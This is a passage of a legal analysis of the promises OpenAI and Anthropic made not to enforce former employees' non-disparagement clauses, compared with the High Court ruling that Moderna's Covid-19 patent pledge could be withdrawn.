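The secrecy term also made it hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI had done what it announced. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed exit agreements, and at first found only five who had publicly reported their release. The paper raised particular concern about former employees who now worked on AI policy or safety testing, where a hidden duty not to criticise OpenAI would be a conflict of interest.

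One LessWrong post asked former employees who were free to speak to say so, so that the silence of the others would become more informative. The idea came from internet companies, which can state on their websites that they have never received a secret government demand for customer data, and delete the statement if one arrives. A commenter on *OpenAI Fallout*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that OpenAI had never claimed to be releasing "all" its former staff, and suspected that it might have left out prominent safety researchers. Bloomberg reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

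Piper was confident that the release was real and widespread. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the emails went out, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. They did not belong to any obvious group that OpenAI might have favored. Many others also confirmed their release to her. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and received no email, and she thought such a person would probably have contacted her anonymously. She also saw little reason for OpenAI to secretly hold some people to the clause after announcing the opposite, since this would be very unpopular, hard to hide and of little benefit to the company.

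Hilton had received the message himself and believed he was in the same position as most former employees. He said few had spoken publicly because some were still deciding what to say and many did not want their names attached to a controversy. He added that most had no wish to disparage OpenAI, so the release made little difference to their lives. Hilton disclosed that he still had a financial interest in the company. He also warned that some legal ambiguity remained and that OpenAI still had other ways to retaliate, and he hoped the company would clear up both issues.

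Piper's evidence is the best available on this question. Former employees' silence is weaker evidence, because most of them would have stayed quiet whether or not OpenAI had released them. Piper's half-dozen contacts were not a random sample, since people who talk to reporters may differ from those who do not, but it is hard to see how OpenAI could have known who would talk to her and favoured them. Her evidence cannot show how many people received an actual release and how many received only a statement that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the clauses. OpenAI could have made a generous gesture to nearly everybody and still have left a large share of them with only a promise that it can withdraw.

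### Enforcement since 2024

As of late 2026, there are no public reports of OpenAI enforcing a non-disparagement clause against a former employee or restoring such clauses to its standard exit papers. In August 2024, Altman maintained that the company had also never used its power to cancel vested equity. This record is reassuring in practice, but inaction alone has little legal effect.

The new paperwork is harder to check. In July 2024, after whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, OpenAI said it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. On 1 August, Senator Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements and requested copies of the new versions if it had. His staff had already requested documents twice in July, and his spokesperson told the Washington Post (reprinted in the Press Herald) that OpenAI had not yet supplied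 them.

More recent disputes have been about confidential information. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then criticised it publicly. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI did not give up its right to act on that ground in any of its 2024 promises.

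## Anthropic's promise not to enforce non-disparagement clauses over safety concerns

Anthropic made its promise in a comment on the forum LessWrong, whereas OpenAI wrote to most of its former employees individually. Anthropic's promise covers only criticism about safety. A former Anthropic employee who wants to rely on it has to work out whether the comment's author had the authority to bind the company, and which criticisms are about safety.

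### The exchange on LessWrong

In mid-2024, several weeks after the news about OpenAI's exit agreements, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the site that Anthropic had used similar agreements. Citing private information he could not share, he said the company had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to say anything bad about it and never to tell anyone about that promise. He was not aware of Anthropic withholding anyone's vested equity.

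Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, answered in early July. He wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had put standard non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had since decided that this practice conflicted with its mission. The number of people who signed is not public. One commenter pointed out that employers usually offer severance only to staff they dismiss or lay off, and a former employee who left in mid-2023 reported receiving no such agreement.

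Most of the argument was about secrecy. McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka objected that the agreements he knew of clearly forbade people to mention the clause. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who had signed one, confirmed that his was very explicit, though he thought McCandlish might not have known about it. McCandlish then explained that Anthropic was not denying it had used confidential agreements, but that people could now talk about having signed one, "regardless of whether there was a non-disclosure previously preventing it".

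A court could read Anthropic's original comment as its interpretation of some badly drafted agreements, which would not help someone whose agreement clearly contained a restriction. The later comment lifts the restriction for those people too.

Between them, the two comments contain four statements that could affect a former employee's rights.

| Statement | Most likely legal effect | Can Anthropic withdraw it? |
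|---|---|---|
| Anyone who signed is "free to state that fact" | Waiver of secrecy about the clause, possibly a release | If it is only a waiver, yes, for people who have not yet spoken |
| Anthropic "will not enforce" the clause against people who raise safety concerns | Waiver limited to one subject; promissory estoppel for people who rely on it | Yes, for later criticism, with notice |
| Anthropic has been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June | None on agreements people have already signed | Yes |
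| Anthropic will honour its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements | None, because those obligations already bind it | No |

The permission to disclose is the firmest of these. Its wording is closer to a release than "will not enforce" is, because "free" describes the signer's position now and "previously preventing" implies that the duty of secrecy has ended. A court might still doubt that a forum comment was "given to" each former employee, as section 1541 of California's Civil Code requires for a release. But even if the comment were only a waiver, it would be hard to undo, because nobody can make a disclosed fact secret again. The permission covers only the fact of having signed, while confidentiality terms in severance agreements usually also cover the amount of the payment and the negotiations that led to it.

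The change to Anthropic's standard agreements helps only people who sign after it. Nanda thought this odd, and asked why a company that considered the clauses wrong for future employees would not also release past employees from them.

McCandlish wrote of mutual agreements that Anthropic would honour "all of Anthropic's" obligations, meaning what the company owes to others. On that wording, a person with a mutual clause can raise safety concerns while Anthropic must still refrain from disparaging that person. This differs from OpenAI's exception, which left people with mutual clauses bound. Anthropic might argue that it never intended to be bound when the other person is not, so anyone in this position would be wise to get this reading confirmed in writing.

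### What counts as a safety concern

The main promise applies to someone who "wants to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic". McCandlish did not define safety or give examples of criticism the promise would cover.

Suppose a former employee publishes an article with three complaints: Anthropic released a model before finishing its safety tests, an executive misled colleagues about the results, and the company underpaid its contractors. The promise covers the complaint about testing but not the one about pay. The complaint about the executive is harder to classify because it attacks a person's honesty, which non-disparagement clauses are meant to prevent, but the alleged dishonesty was about safety tests. A court would probably treat it as a safety concern, because the former employee could hardly explain the safety problem without mentioning the executive's conduct.

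McCandlish's comment supports a fairly broad meaning. He gave two other examples of Anthropic changing standard corporate practice to suit its mission: its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint some of the company's directors. Because the same comment links the Trust to Anthropic's safety mission, the company would struggle to argue that criticism of the Trust has nothing to do with safety. Criticism of the company's lobbying is less clearly covered, since it might be about AI safety in general rather than safety "at Anthropic".

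It is also unclear whether the promise protects particular statements or the person who makes them. Taken literally, the promise is not to enforce "the non-disparagement agreement" against someone who wants to raise safety concerns, which would leave that person free to complain about pay as well. Few judges would read it that broadly, because anybody could then escape the clause by adding a sentence about safety. Nanda assumed the narrower meaning and asked whether Anthropic would keep enforcing its old clauses on every other subject. McCandlish commented later but did not answer this question.

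Anthropic could also argue that McCandlish had only private complaints in mind, because he wrote that the company would "welcome that feedback". This argument is weak because the discussion was about former employees' public silence, which a promise that let them complain only to Anthropic would not have addressed.

McCandlish also did not name anyone to decide borderline cases. In practice Anthropic decides first, when it chooses whether to bring a claim. If it does, a judge or arbitrator would ask what a reasonable reader would have understood, not what Anthropic's managers privately meant. The speaker has to publish before knowing how that question would be decided. Under California law, promissory estoppel requires a clear promise, and the state Supreme Court explained in *Waller v. Truck Insurance Exchange* (1995) that courts decide doubtful cases against a waiver. Doubt about what the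 promise covers therefore favors Anthropic, so the promise is much safer to rely on for an article about skipped tests than for a memoir about working at the company.

### Whether a cofounder's comment could commit the company

A promise binds a company only if the person who made it had authority, or if the company adopted it afterwards. Under section 2316 of California's Civil Code, a person has actual authority if the company intentionally gave it, or carelessly let that person believe they had it. Section 2317 adds ostensible authority, which most lawyers call apparent authority. It exists when the company, intentionally or carelessly, lets an outsider believe that somebody can act for it.

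According to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), McCandlish was chief technology officer and had spent the year to October 2024 as Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out that policy. Neither job obviously includes authority to change severance agreements. But he wrote as "we", described a review of contracts that had been under way for a month, and told people with concerns to email the human resources department. It would be surprising if he had done all this without asking anyone. The best evidence of his actual authority would be Anthropic's internal messages from that week, which a former employee could demand in a lawsuit.

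Apparent authority has to come from something the company did, since people cannot give themselves authority by claiming to have it. Anthropic had made McCandlish one of its most senior officers and put him in charge of its main safety policy, so outsiders had good reason to think he could speak for it about safety concerns. There was some initial doubt that he had written the comment, because it came from a new, unverified account. According to a note on LessWrong, another cofounder, Jack Clark, confirmed on Twitter that it was Anthropic's official position. Clark's post, dated 4 July 2024, settles who wrote the comment and makes it harder for Anthropic to dismiss it as one executive's personal view.

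Under California's section 2334, apparent authority binds the company only to people who, in good faith and with ordinary care, "incurred a liability or parted with value" because of it. A former employee who risks a breach-of-contract claim by publishing a criticism has arguably incurred a liability, although the nineteenth-century drafters were probably thinking of people who had lent money or delivered goods.

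Even if McCandlish had no authority to make the promise in July, Anthropic may have ratified it by approving it later. In October 2024 the company adopted a similar commitment as formal policy, and it is not known to have disowned McCandlish's comment. Anthropic would be unlikely to win by arguing that McCandlish could not speak for it.

### Whether a former employee can rely on the promise

Anthropic would have better arguments than lack of authority. Its former employees gave nothing for the promise, "will not enforce" does not clearly end their duty not to disparage the company, and their agreements may require any waiver to be signed. Anthropic could also point out that McCandlish told people with concerns to email human resources, and argue that a careful person would have asked for a proper release before publishing anything.

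The last of these is less fair than it looks. Someone who asks for a release reveals that they may be about to criticise the company, and people who signed a confidential agreement have particular reason to be nervous about that. McCandlish also invited people to email if they had concerns about their agreements, but he told everyone, without requiring an email, that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against safety concerns.

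The former employee has a written promise on this exact subject from a senior officer, and another cofounder confirmed it in public. The promise was meant to make people feel free to speak, so Anthropic can hardly claim to be surprised when somebody does. It also helped Anthropic's public relations by answering a damaging accusation while the company was presenting itself as the more responsible developer. That benefit is probably not consideration, because the former employees did not provide it, but it would make a judge less sympathetic to Anthropic if the company went back on its promise after an article had been published.

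An employee whose criticism is plainly about safety and appears while the promise stands has a stronger case than Anthropic. The employee can argue that the promise waived the clause and, if they spoke because of the promise, that promissory estoppel also prevents enforcement. The employee's case is much weaker if the criticism is only arguably about safety, and they may have no case for new criticism made after Anthropic clearly withdraws the promise. It is hard for outsiders to judge what an employee risks by getting this wrong, because Anthropic's severance agreements, unlike OpenAI's exit agreement, do not appear to be public. The employee would apparently keep their vested equity but could owe damages or have to return severance pay.

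People who signed employment contracts outside the United States need separate advice, because another country's law probably governs those contracts. In England, for example, under *Rock Advertising*, a forum comment could not amend a contract that requires changes to be signed.

Nanda later added to his comment that Anthropic had released him from his entire non-disparagement agreement, and had "not just made a specific safety exception". He took this as a good sign but wrote that the company's position on other employees "remains unclear". Unlike the public promise, this release was personal to Nanda and covers no one else. If anything, it helps Anthropic argue that the LessWrong comment was not a general release, because if it had been, Nanda would not have needed his own. His release also shows that the company was willing to grant full releases in 2024, at least to a well-known researcher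 who asked in public.

### From a comment to a policy

The commitment in version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024, has two parts. Anthropic will not impose non-disparagement obligations on current or former staff or job applicants if that "could impede or discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns". Any non-disparagement clause in an agreement it offers will also not prevent people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. The commitment almost certainly first appeared in version 2.0, because the only earlier version dates from September 2023 and, according to McCandlish, Anthropic did not start removing these clauses from its standard agreements until June 2024.

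The wording is unchanged in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, and Anthropic kept it when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, contains both sentences word for word. On a page last updated on 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

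The policy is better than the comment in some ways. The company's board approves it, so it is clearly Anthropic's position. It includes the word "publicly", so the argument about private feedback no longer applies. Its test is also more generous, because it covers clauses that discourage people from speaking even if the company never enforces them. A vaguely worded clause with a safety exception in small print might fail that test.

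The policy mainly covers Anthropic's future agreements, while the comment was about agreements that people had already signed. A former employee could argue that enforcing an old clause counts as "imposing" it, and the policy's mention of former employees gives this some support. But this is not the most natural reading, since a company can also impose new terms on former employees, for instance in a settlement. Anyone who signed before the change still depends mostly on what McCandlish wrote.

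Later signers should have stronger protection than either promise provides. If Anthropic followed its policy, any non-disparagement clause they signed includes the safety exception. The exception is then a term of the contract, and Anthropic cannot remove it by revising the policy. If Anthropic left the exception out by mistake, the signer would have to argue that the policy itself was a promise they relied on when they signed.

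Anthropic would answer that the policy is not a binding promise. It describes the document as a "voluntary framework" and a "living document", which sounds more like a statement of intention than a contract. But the governance section begins with "We commit", and its sentences about non-disparagement are much more specific than most of the policy's goals. An employee who signed a severance agreement because of those sentences would have a reasonable argument under promissory estoppel, at least for the period when they were in force.

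The policy also gives Anthropic some power to interpret its terms. In version 2.0, Anthropic said it would resolve unintended ambiguities according to the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, and in version 3.4 the officer still makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". So if "safety concerns" is ambiguous, the executive who decides what it covers could be someone the critic is accusing. A court would not have to accept that decision when interpreting a signed contract, but Anthropic could argue that anyone who relied on the policy also relied on this part of it. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic has promised to investigate them. This may put pressure on the company, but it does not give a critic a defence to a lawsuit.

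Above all, Anthropic can change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2024 the company committed to publishing each new version "before any changes take effect". Version 3.4 requires publication only "prior to or on" the effective date, so an employee could learn of a change on the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

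One of those changes affected a much more prominent commitment. Under earlier versions, Anthropic was to hold back its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. The February rewrite made some of Anthropic's commitments to delay development depend on what other companies do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic argued that pausing alone could let less careful developers set the pace. People who rely on the policy now know that Anthropic will revise even its central commitments when it thinks circumstances have changed, so it is harder for them to claim that they reasonably believed a lesser one was permanent.

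Even if Anthropic deleted the non-disparagement commitment next year, it would still have trouble suing over an article that a former employee had published in reliance on the current version. Employers' power to revise a general policy is also limited, and California's law on published safety frameworks may limit it further. Nor would deleting the commitment clearly withdraw McCandlish's promise. Readers could infer from the deletion that Anthropic might use non-disparagement clauses again, but not that it meant to enforce the old ones. To withdraw the 2024 waiver, Anthropic would need to announce that specifically, preferably by writing to the people who signed the old clauses.

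## Moderna's patent pledge and the court ruling that it could be revoked

Anthropic has not tried to withdraw its promise, so no court has had to decide whether it can. The vaccine maker Moderna withdrew a similar public promise, and in 2024 a judge in London held a full trial on whether it could. But Moderna had promised not to enforce its patents rather than a contract term, and this difference affects how much a former employee can learn from the ruling.

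A patent lets its owner stop everyone else from using an invention, including people the owner has never dealt with. Under section 60 of the UK Patents Act 1977, using the invention is an infringement only if the owner has not consented, so permission is a defence even if the owner got nothing in return. No statute gives a former employee the same defence to a claim for breach of a non-disparagement clause, so the employee has to show a release, a waiver, a binding promise or an estoppel. The employee of a company like Anthropic is also worse placed than a rival manufacturer in one respect, because the employee, unlike the manufacturer, has signed an agreement that may restrict how the company can change its terms.

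### The pledge and the lawsuits

Moderna published its pledge on 8 October 2020, before regulators in Europe or the United States had authorised any Covid-19 vaccine. The company said that, "while the pandemic continues", it would not enforce its Covid-19 patents against companies making vaccines for the disease. It also offered to license the patents after the pandemic. Pfizer and BioNTech, which were jointly developing a vaccine with the same mRNA technology, learned of the pledge almost immediately.

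On 7 March 2022 Moderna issued what it called an update, saying it would never enforce the patents against vaccines made solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries. It said that supply was no longer a barrier everywhere else, and that it expected companies using its technology there to respect its intellectual property. Moderna first sued Pfizer and BioNTech that August and brought its English claim in September. The World Health Organization (WHO) ended its declaration of an international emergency on 5 May 2023.

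Mr Justice Richards gave the High Court's judgment on the pledge on 2 July 2024, in *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* [2024] EWHC 1648 (Pat). Mr Justice Meade dealt with the patents and found one invalid and the other valid and infringed, so Pfizer and BioNTech needed the pledge as a defence. Moderna did not seek money for anything they did before its March 2022 update, so the dispute was about the next 14 months, up to the end of the WHO emergency.

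### Whom the pledge covered, and for how long

Moderna argued that its pledge did not cover Pfizer and BioNTech because they had started work before it and had always insisted that they were using their own technology, so Moderna's patents had never hindered them. The judge disagreed because the pledge's wording covered anyone "making vaccines intended to combat the pandemic", whether or not they needed Moderna's patents or thought they were using them. Moderna had also written that other vaccines already in development might use its technology, and had not excluded them.

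This part of the ruling is useful to former employees who publish a criticism believing that the non-disparagement clause doesn't cover it, and later learn that a court disagrees. Under the judge's approach, a promise that covers a kind of conduct applies to everyone who engages in it, including people who thought they didn't need the promise.

The end of the pandemic was harder to define. Moderna argued that it had ended country by country as vaccines became plentiful, which in the United Kingdom meant July 2021. The judge thought it contradictory for a pandemic to end one country at a time. Nobody knew in October 2020 whether a vaccine would work, so a reader of the pledge would not have assumed that a good supply meant the end of the problem. Pfizer and BioNTech argued for 5 May 2023, but that date was not in the pledge either. The judge preferred it if he had to choose, but he found that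 Moderna had given no clear way to identify the end date, and a company making vaccines every day would need to know exactly when it had to stop.

The same difficulty arises with Anthropic's promise, which is limited by subject but not by time. Although Moderna's pledge was vague, the judge still gave Pfizer and BioNTech the benefit of it for 17 months. The vagueness did count against them when they argued that the pledge was a contractual offer.

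### The notice at the end of the pledge

Publicly traded American companies usually end their press releases with a notice about "forward-looking statements". The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from some claims by disappointed investors if they identify their predictions as predictions and warn readers what could go wrong. Moderna put such a notice under its pledge. It called its forward-looking statements "neither promises nor guarantees", advised readers not to "place undue reliance" on them, and said they "speak only as of the date hereof".

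The judge accepted that this was largely standard wording written for securities law, but he did not think a reasonable reader would skip it. In paragraph 51 of the judgment, he concluded from the wording that Moderna had kept the right to change its mind and enforce its patents during the pandemic. He also concluded that what Moderna had said about enforcement was not a promise, even before it changed its mind.

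Pfizer and BioNTech replied that the notice was for investors and had nothing to do with vaccine makers. The judge pointed out that in every example they gave of the notice affecting an investor, Moderna had changed its mind. They also argued that his reading made the pledge pointless. Moderna had said it wanted to remove barriers to vaccine development, they said, but no manufacturer would feel safe investing in a factory if Moderna could sue as soon as it opened. He answered that the pledge was still useful because manufacturers could infer from it that Moderna would probably agree to a binding contract if asked.

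That answer is somewhat unconvincing, because a manufacturer could have asked for a licence without any pledge, and the public would have given Moderna little credit for announcing that it was open to requests. Still, Anthropic could make the same argument, that McCandlish's comment mainly told people they would get a favourable answer if they asked for a release.

Anthropic would lack the notice, however. McCandlish wrote nothing like "neither promises nor guarantees", and former OpenAI employees who described their emails reported no such language. The ruling does more to weaken the position of someone who relies only on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic merely calls that policy voluntary, while Moderna expressly denied that its statements were promises.

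A former employee should therefore read the whole announcement, including any standard text. A company that wants people to trust its promise should leave such a notice out, or at least state that the notice does not apply to the promise. If securities lawyers insist on a notice in the press release, the company can send each former employee a separate document releasing them.

### Why the pledge was not a contract

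Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the pledge was an offer and that they had accepted it by making vaccines, creating a unilateral contract like the one in the smoke-ball case. If they were right, Moderna could not have ended the arrangement early just by issuing an update. Moderna runs its business from Massachusetts, so the judge applied that state's contract law. The judge had help from Roderick Ireland, a former chief justice of the state, for Pfizer and BioNTech, and from the treatise writer Timothy Murray for Moderna.

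The argument failed at the start because Moderna had made no offer. Someone who makes an offer shows a willingness to be bound if the other side accepts, but Moderna had written that it was promising nothing. The uncertain end date supported this conclusion, since people who mean to commit themselves usually say for how long.

The judge then asked whether Pfizer and BioNTech would have accepted an offer if there had been one. According to Ireland, anyone who knows about an offer and meets its terms has accepted it, whatever their motives. He cited an example from the Restatement in which a man informs on a criminal friend to ease his conscience and avenge a beating, and still gets the advertised reward because he knew about it. Murray relied on an example from Williston's treatise in which someone finds a lost watch and returns it to an owner who has offered a reward. Returning the watch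 does not show whether the finder is claiming the reward or just being honest.

The judge preferred Murray's view. Doing the requested act while knowing of the offer creates a presumption of acceptance, but where the act is ambiguous a court can look at the circumstances and, if necessary, at what the person actually intended. Pfizer and BioNTech's conduct was ambiguous because they had been making their vaccine all along. In July 2020, three months before the pledge, they had agreed to supply 30 million doses to the British government. An observer that winter would have assumed that they were carrying on with their own plans. They also conceded that they had not acted on the pledge. For the same reasons, the judge found that they had given Moderna no consideration.

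A former employee will often look more like the honest finder of the watch than like someone claiming a reward. Suppose an engineer signs a book contract in March, the company announces in May that it will not enforce its non-disparagement clauses, and the book comes out in September. Even if the engineer knew about the announcement before publication, a court could find that the book would have appeared anyway. The engineer would have a stronger case with evidence that the promise changed a decision, such as restoring a chapter that the publisher's lawyers had cut. Even then, the company can argue that it never asked for the book and so offered no bargain.

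The judge did reject Moderna's argument that Pfizer and BioNTech had refused its offer by denying that they infringed the patents. The judge saw no inconsistency, because Moderna had asked, if anything, for vaccines, not an admission of infringement. A former employee sued after a similar promise should likewise be able to argue both that the clause is invalid or doesn't cover the criticism, and that the company promised not to enforce it.

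### Why the pledge was not a waiver under US federal law

Pfizer and BioNTech also argued that Moderna had waived its rights under American federal law, which governs US patents. The argument seemed promising because the experts on both sides agreed that a waiver is binding even if nobody relied on it, and that its maker can't revoke it. Pfizer and BioNTech's expert was Kathleen O'Malley, a retired judge of the federal appeals court that hears patent cases. She argued that a patent is a bundle of rights, and that its owner can give up some of them, such as the right to sue over what others do during a pandemic, and keep the rest.

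Moderna's expert, the patent scholar Donald Chisum, thought that a promise not to sue for a limited time was different from a waiver. American courts had previously dealt with such promises through estoppel or implied licence, which both normally require the person being sued to show reliance on the promise. If the same promise also counted as a waiver, nobody would need to prove reliance. Chisum first suggested that courts might add a reliance requirement to waivers of patent rights, but he withdrew the suggestion at trial because the US Supreme Court had held in *Morgan v. Sundance* (2022) that federal courts should not make up special waiver rules for particular areas of law.

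Neither side could find a case that settled the matter. In *Winbond* (2001), a patent owner had said it would make its invention public if an industry body adopted it as a standard, but the body never did. In *Qualcomm* (2008), the owner had not given up its patents but hidden them from a standards body, hoping to collect royalties later. In *Presidio* (2018), there was evidence that a company had a policy of not enforcing patents, and the trial court let a waiver defence go forward without deciding whether it was correct.

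The judge agreed with Chisum. He described Moderna's pledge as a "temporary forbearance to sue" and not a waiver, because an earlier American decision required a waived right to be "gone beyond recall", and Moderna would regain all its rights when the pandemic ended. He admitted that he might have decided otherwise if O'Malley had given a better answer to Chisum's concern. He also held that Moderna could retract even a waiver until Pfizer and BioNTech had materially changed their position in reliance on it. Moderna had to tell them of the retraction but did not have to give them reasonable notice.

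This part of the judgment does not apply directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the judge was predicting how American federal courts would treat patents. An American court deciding a claim under a severance agreement would normally use state contract law. New York's highest court requires a party to give notice and a reasonable time to perform before withdrawing a waiver of a contract right. The judge discussed *La Guardia v. Holiday* (2000), in which a hotel franchisor had let a franchisee pay up to 60 days late. The American court held that the franchisor could not punish the franchisee for late payments it had already excused, and applied New York principles to decide how much notice the franchisor owed before insisting on prompt payment again.

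His reason for finding no waiver also depends on the time limit in Moderna's pledge. McCandlish put no time limit on Anthropic's promise, and OpenAI told some former employees that it "is releasing" them. A court could accept that a temporary promise leaves the right intact and still hold that a company has waived a right it said it would never use. Some of OpenAI's emails said more vaguely that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is closer to what Moderna wrote.

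### Consent that lasted until Moderna withdrew it

The judge accepted Pfizer and BioNTech's simplest argument, holding that Moderna had consented, under section 60 of the Patents Act, to their use of its patents from 8 October 2020 to 7 March 2022. Under the statute, it did not matter that they had given nothing for this consent and had not acted because of it.

Moderna objected that promising not to sue is not the same as consenting. The judge agreed that the two can differ. Someone who tells a neighbour, "I won't take you to court if you drive my car to the supermarket", may still object to the neighbour taking the car. But a patent gives its owner only the power to go to court to stop others from using the invention, so an owner who announces that it won't use that power has, for practical purposes, given permission.

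A non-disparagement clause is somewhere between the patent and the car. The company's main remedy is to sue, so a promise not to enforce the clause looks much like permission to speak. But the criticism may still breach the agreement, which may let the company respond in other ways, such as recovering equity or stopping severance payments. A careful former employee would want the company to permit the criticism or promise not to use any remedy, rather than promise only not to sue.

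Because the consent was not part of a contract, Moderna could withdraw it. The judge took this to be the ordinary meaning of consent, which people can give and then take back. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that Moderna's March 2022 statement was too unclear to be a withdrawal, because Moderna had called it an "update" and had not announced that the pandemic was over. The judge found the meaning clear enough from the contrast Moderna drew between the 92 poorer countries and the rest of the world. The *Wall Street Journal* had understood the statement the same way on the day it was issued, and quoted Moderna's chief executive asking "why we should not get rewarded for the things we invented".

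So a company can withdraw a promise without using the word "withdraw". If Anthropic published a statement that it would always protect criticism about catastrophic risks but expected former employees to honour their agreements on other matters, the statement might withdraw any broader promise McCandlish had made.

Pfizer and BioNTech also asked for time to stop infringing after the update. The judge refused because the case they cited involved a licence with contractual force, and they had no contract. On his approach, a critic whom a promise protected on day 90 would be exposed as soon as the company withdrew it on day 180, without the grace period that New York law would allow. Even in England, the result might be less harsh if the promise concerned a contract. In *Tool Metal v Tungsten Electric* (1955), a company had agreed to suspend payments that its licensee owed it, and the House of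 Lords required reasonable notice before the payments resumed. But the licensee there had acted on the concession.

The finding of consent is not completely secure. In an earlier case, *United Wire v Screen Repair Services*, a Court of Appeal judge had written that consent to patent infringement "must mean contractual consent". If that were right, Pfizer and BioNTech would have had no protection. Neither side had mentioned the remark, but Mr Justice Richards found it himself and decided that it was not part of the earlier court's reasons for its decision. An appeal court could disagree with him on that point.

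Moderna had little to gain from challenging the finding, as it was not claiming money for the earlier period. But it had reserved the argument that damages for the later period might take account of the "springboard", or head start, that Pfizer and BioNTech had got from infringing before March 2022. That is much harder to argue if they had permission at the time. A former employee whose protected articles built an audience for a later, unprotected book might similarly need to argue that the articles were permitted when they were published.

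### What proof of reliance could have changed

Before the trial, Pfizer and BioNTech conceded that they had no evidence of having acted on the pledge, relied on it or been induced by it to make their vaccine, and that they had never told Moderna they were acting or relying on it. They dropped their defences of estoppel and implied licence, which depended on reliance. The High Court of Justice therefore never decided whether Moderna could have sued a company that had built a factory because of the pledge.

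| Defence | Result | What proof of reliance could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Consent under the UK Patents Act | Succeeded up to 7 March 2022 | Nothing for that period; possibly an argument that Moderna could not withdraw the consent |
| Unilateral contract under Massachusetts law | Failed | Evidence of acceptance and consideration, but Moderna would still have made no offer |
| Waiver under US federal law | Failed | A limit on retraction, if the pledge was a waiver at all |
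| Estoppel or implied licence | Dropped before trial | A central element of the defence |

Relying on the pledge would not have guaranteed a manufacturer a win. Moderna had advised readers against "undue reliance", and could have argued that a sensible manufacturer would have asked for a licence before spending millions. The judge also thought a waiver under American law could be a defence only in American courts, and he might have said the same of an American estoppel. But a company that built its factory after reading the pledge would have had a much more sympathetic case, and the judge would have had to explain why it was fair for Moderna to invite that investment and then sue over the result.

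Former employees are usually in a better position on this point than Pfizer and BioNTech. Many of them stay silent because of the clause, and they can often show what changed their minds. An email asking a lawyer whether the promise is safe to rely on would be good evidence, as would a draft that someone put aside and resumed after the announcement.

### Contreras's criticism and market reliance

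Jorge Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, wrote *No Take Backs* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2022) after Moderna first sued. He argued that the pledge had two stages, with free use of the patents during the pandemic and paid licences afterwards. He reasoned that Moderna had already chosen when free use would end, so it could not later decide to end it sooner.

After the judgment, Contreras (2024), in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, welcomed the finding that a pledge can have legal effect but objected to the weight the judge gave the forward-looking notice. Contreras argued that the notice exists to prevent shareholder lawsuits and "almost certainly played no role" in what Moderna originally meant to promise, so the judge should have ignored it and held Moderna to its word until May 2023. Many industries depend on patent pledges, including telecommunications,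 computing, transport and agriculture, and Contreras worried that companies will be reluctant to build on pledges that can be taken back at any time.

Contreras is right that few vaccine makers would have looked in a securities notice for the terms of a patent promise. But the notice listed "Moderna's stance with respect to enforcement and licensing" among the forward-looking statements, so somebody had adapted the standard text for this announcement. It is hard to ask a court to disregard a sentence that names the promise in dispute.

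The notice also mattered less to the result than the criticism suggests. Without it, Pfizer and BioNTech would have had a better argument that Moderna made an offer, but they would still have lost on acceptance because they would have made the vaccines anyway. The judge rejected the waiver argument mainly because the pledge was temporary, and he thought consent was revocable by its nature. Only evidence that they had relied on the pledge would have given Pfizer and BioNTech a good answer to these points.

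Contreras thought they could have found some. Even if Pfizer would have made the vaccine without the pledge, it would surely have charged a different price if it had expected to pay Moderna a royalty. This is plausible for contracts that Pfizer and BioNTech signed after October 2020, but less so for the 30 million doses they had already agreed to sell to Britain. They would also have needed evidence that someone setting prices had thought about Moderna's patents. That evidence may not exist if, as they maintained, they believed they were using their own technology.

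Contreras had proposed a more general solution, called "market reliance", in a 2015 article on patent pledges. Promissory estoppel usually requires each person to prove that the promise influenced them. That is awkward when the promise is made to an entire industry, because companies choose designs, suppliers and prices partly in response to what other companies have chosen. Contreras suggested that courts presume reliance when a patent owner makes a public pledge to the market. The idea comes from American securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court allowed investors to sue over false public statements without each proving that they had read them. In an efficient market, the share price reflects public information, so anyone who buys at that price relies indirectly on that information.

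The comparison with share prices is also the theory's weak point. A share price is a single number that responds quickly to public statements and affects every buyer. A patent pledge has no comparable way to affect a manufacturer who has never read it. A promise about non-disparagement clauses has even less of a market to affect, although it might help former employees indirectly, for example if a newspaper's lawyers become willing to let it print what those employees say.

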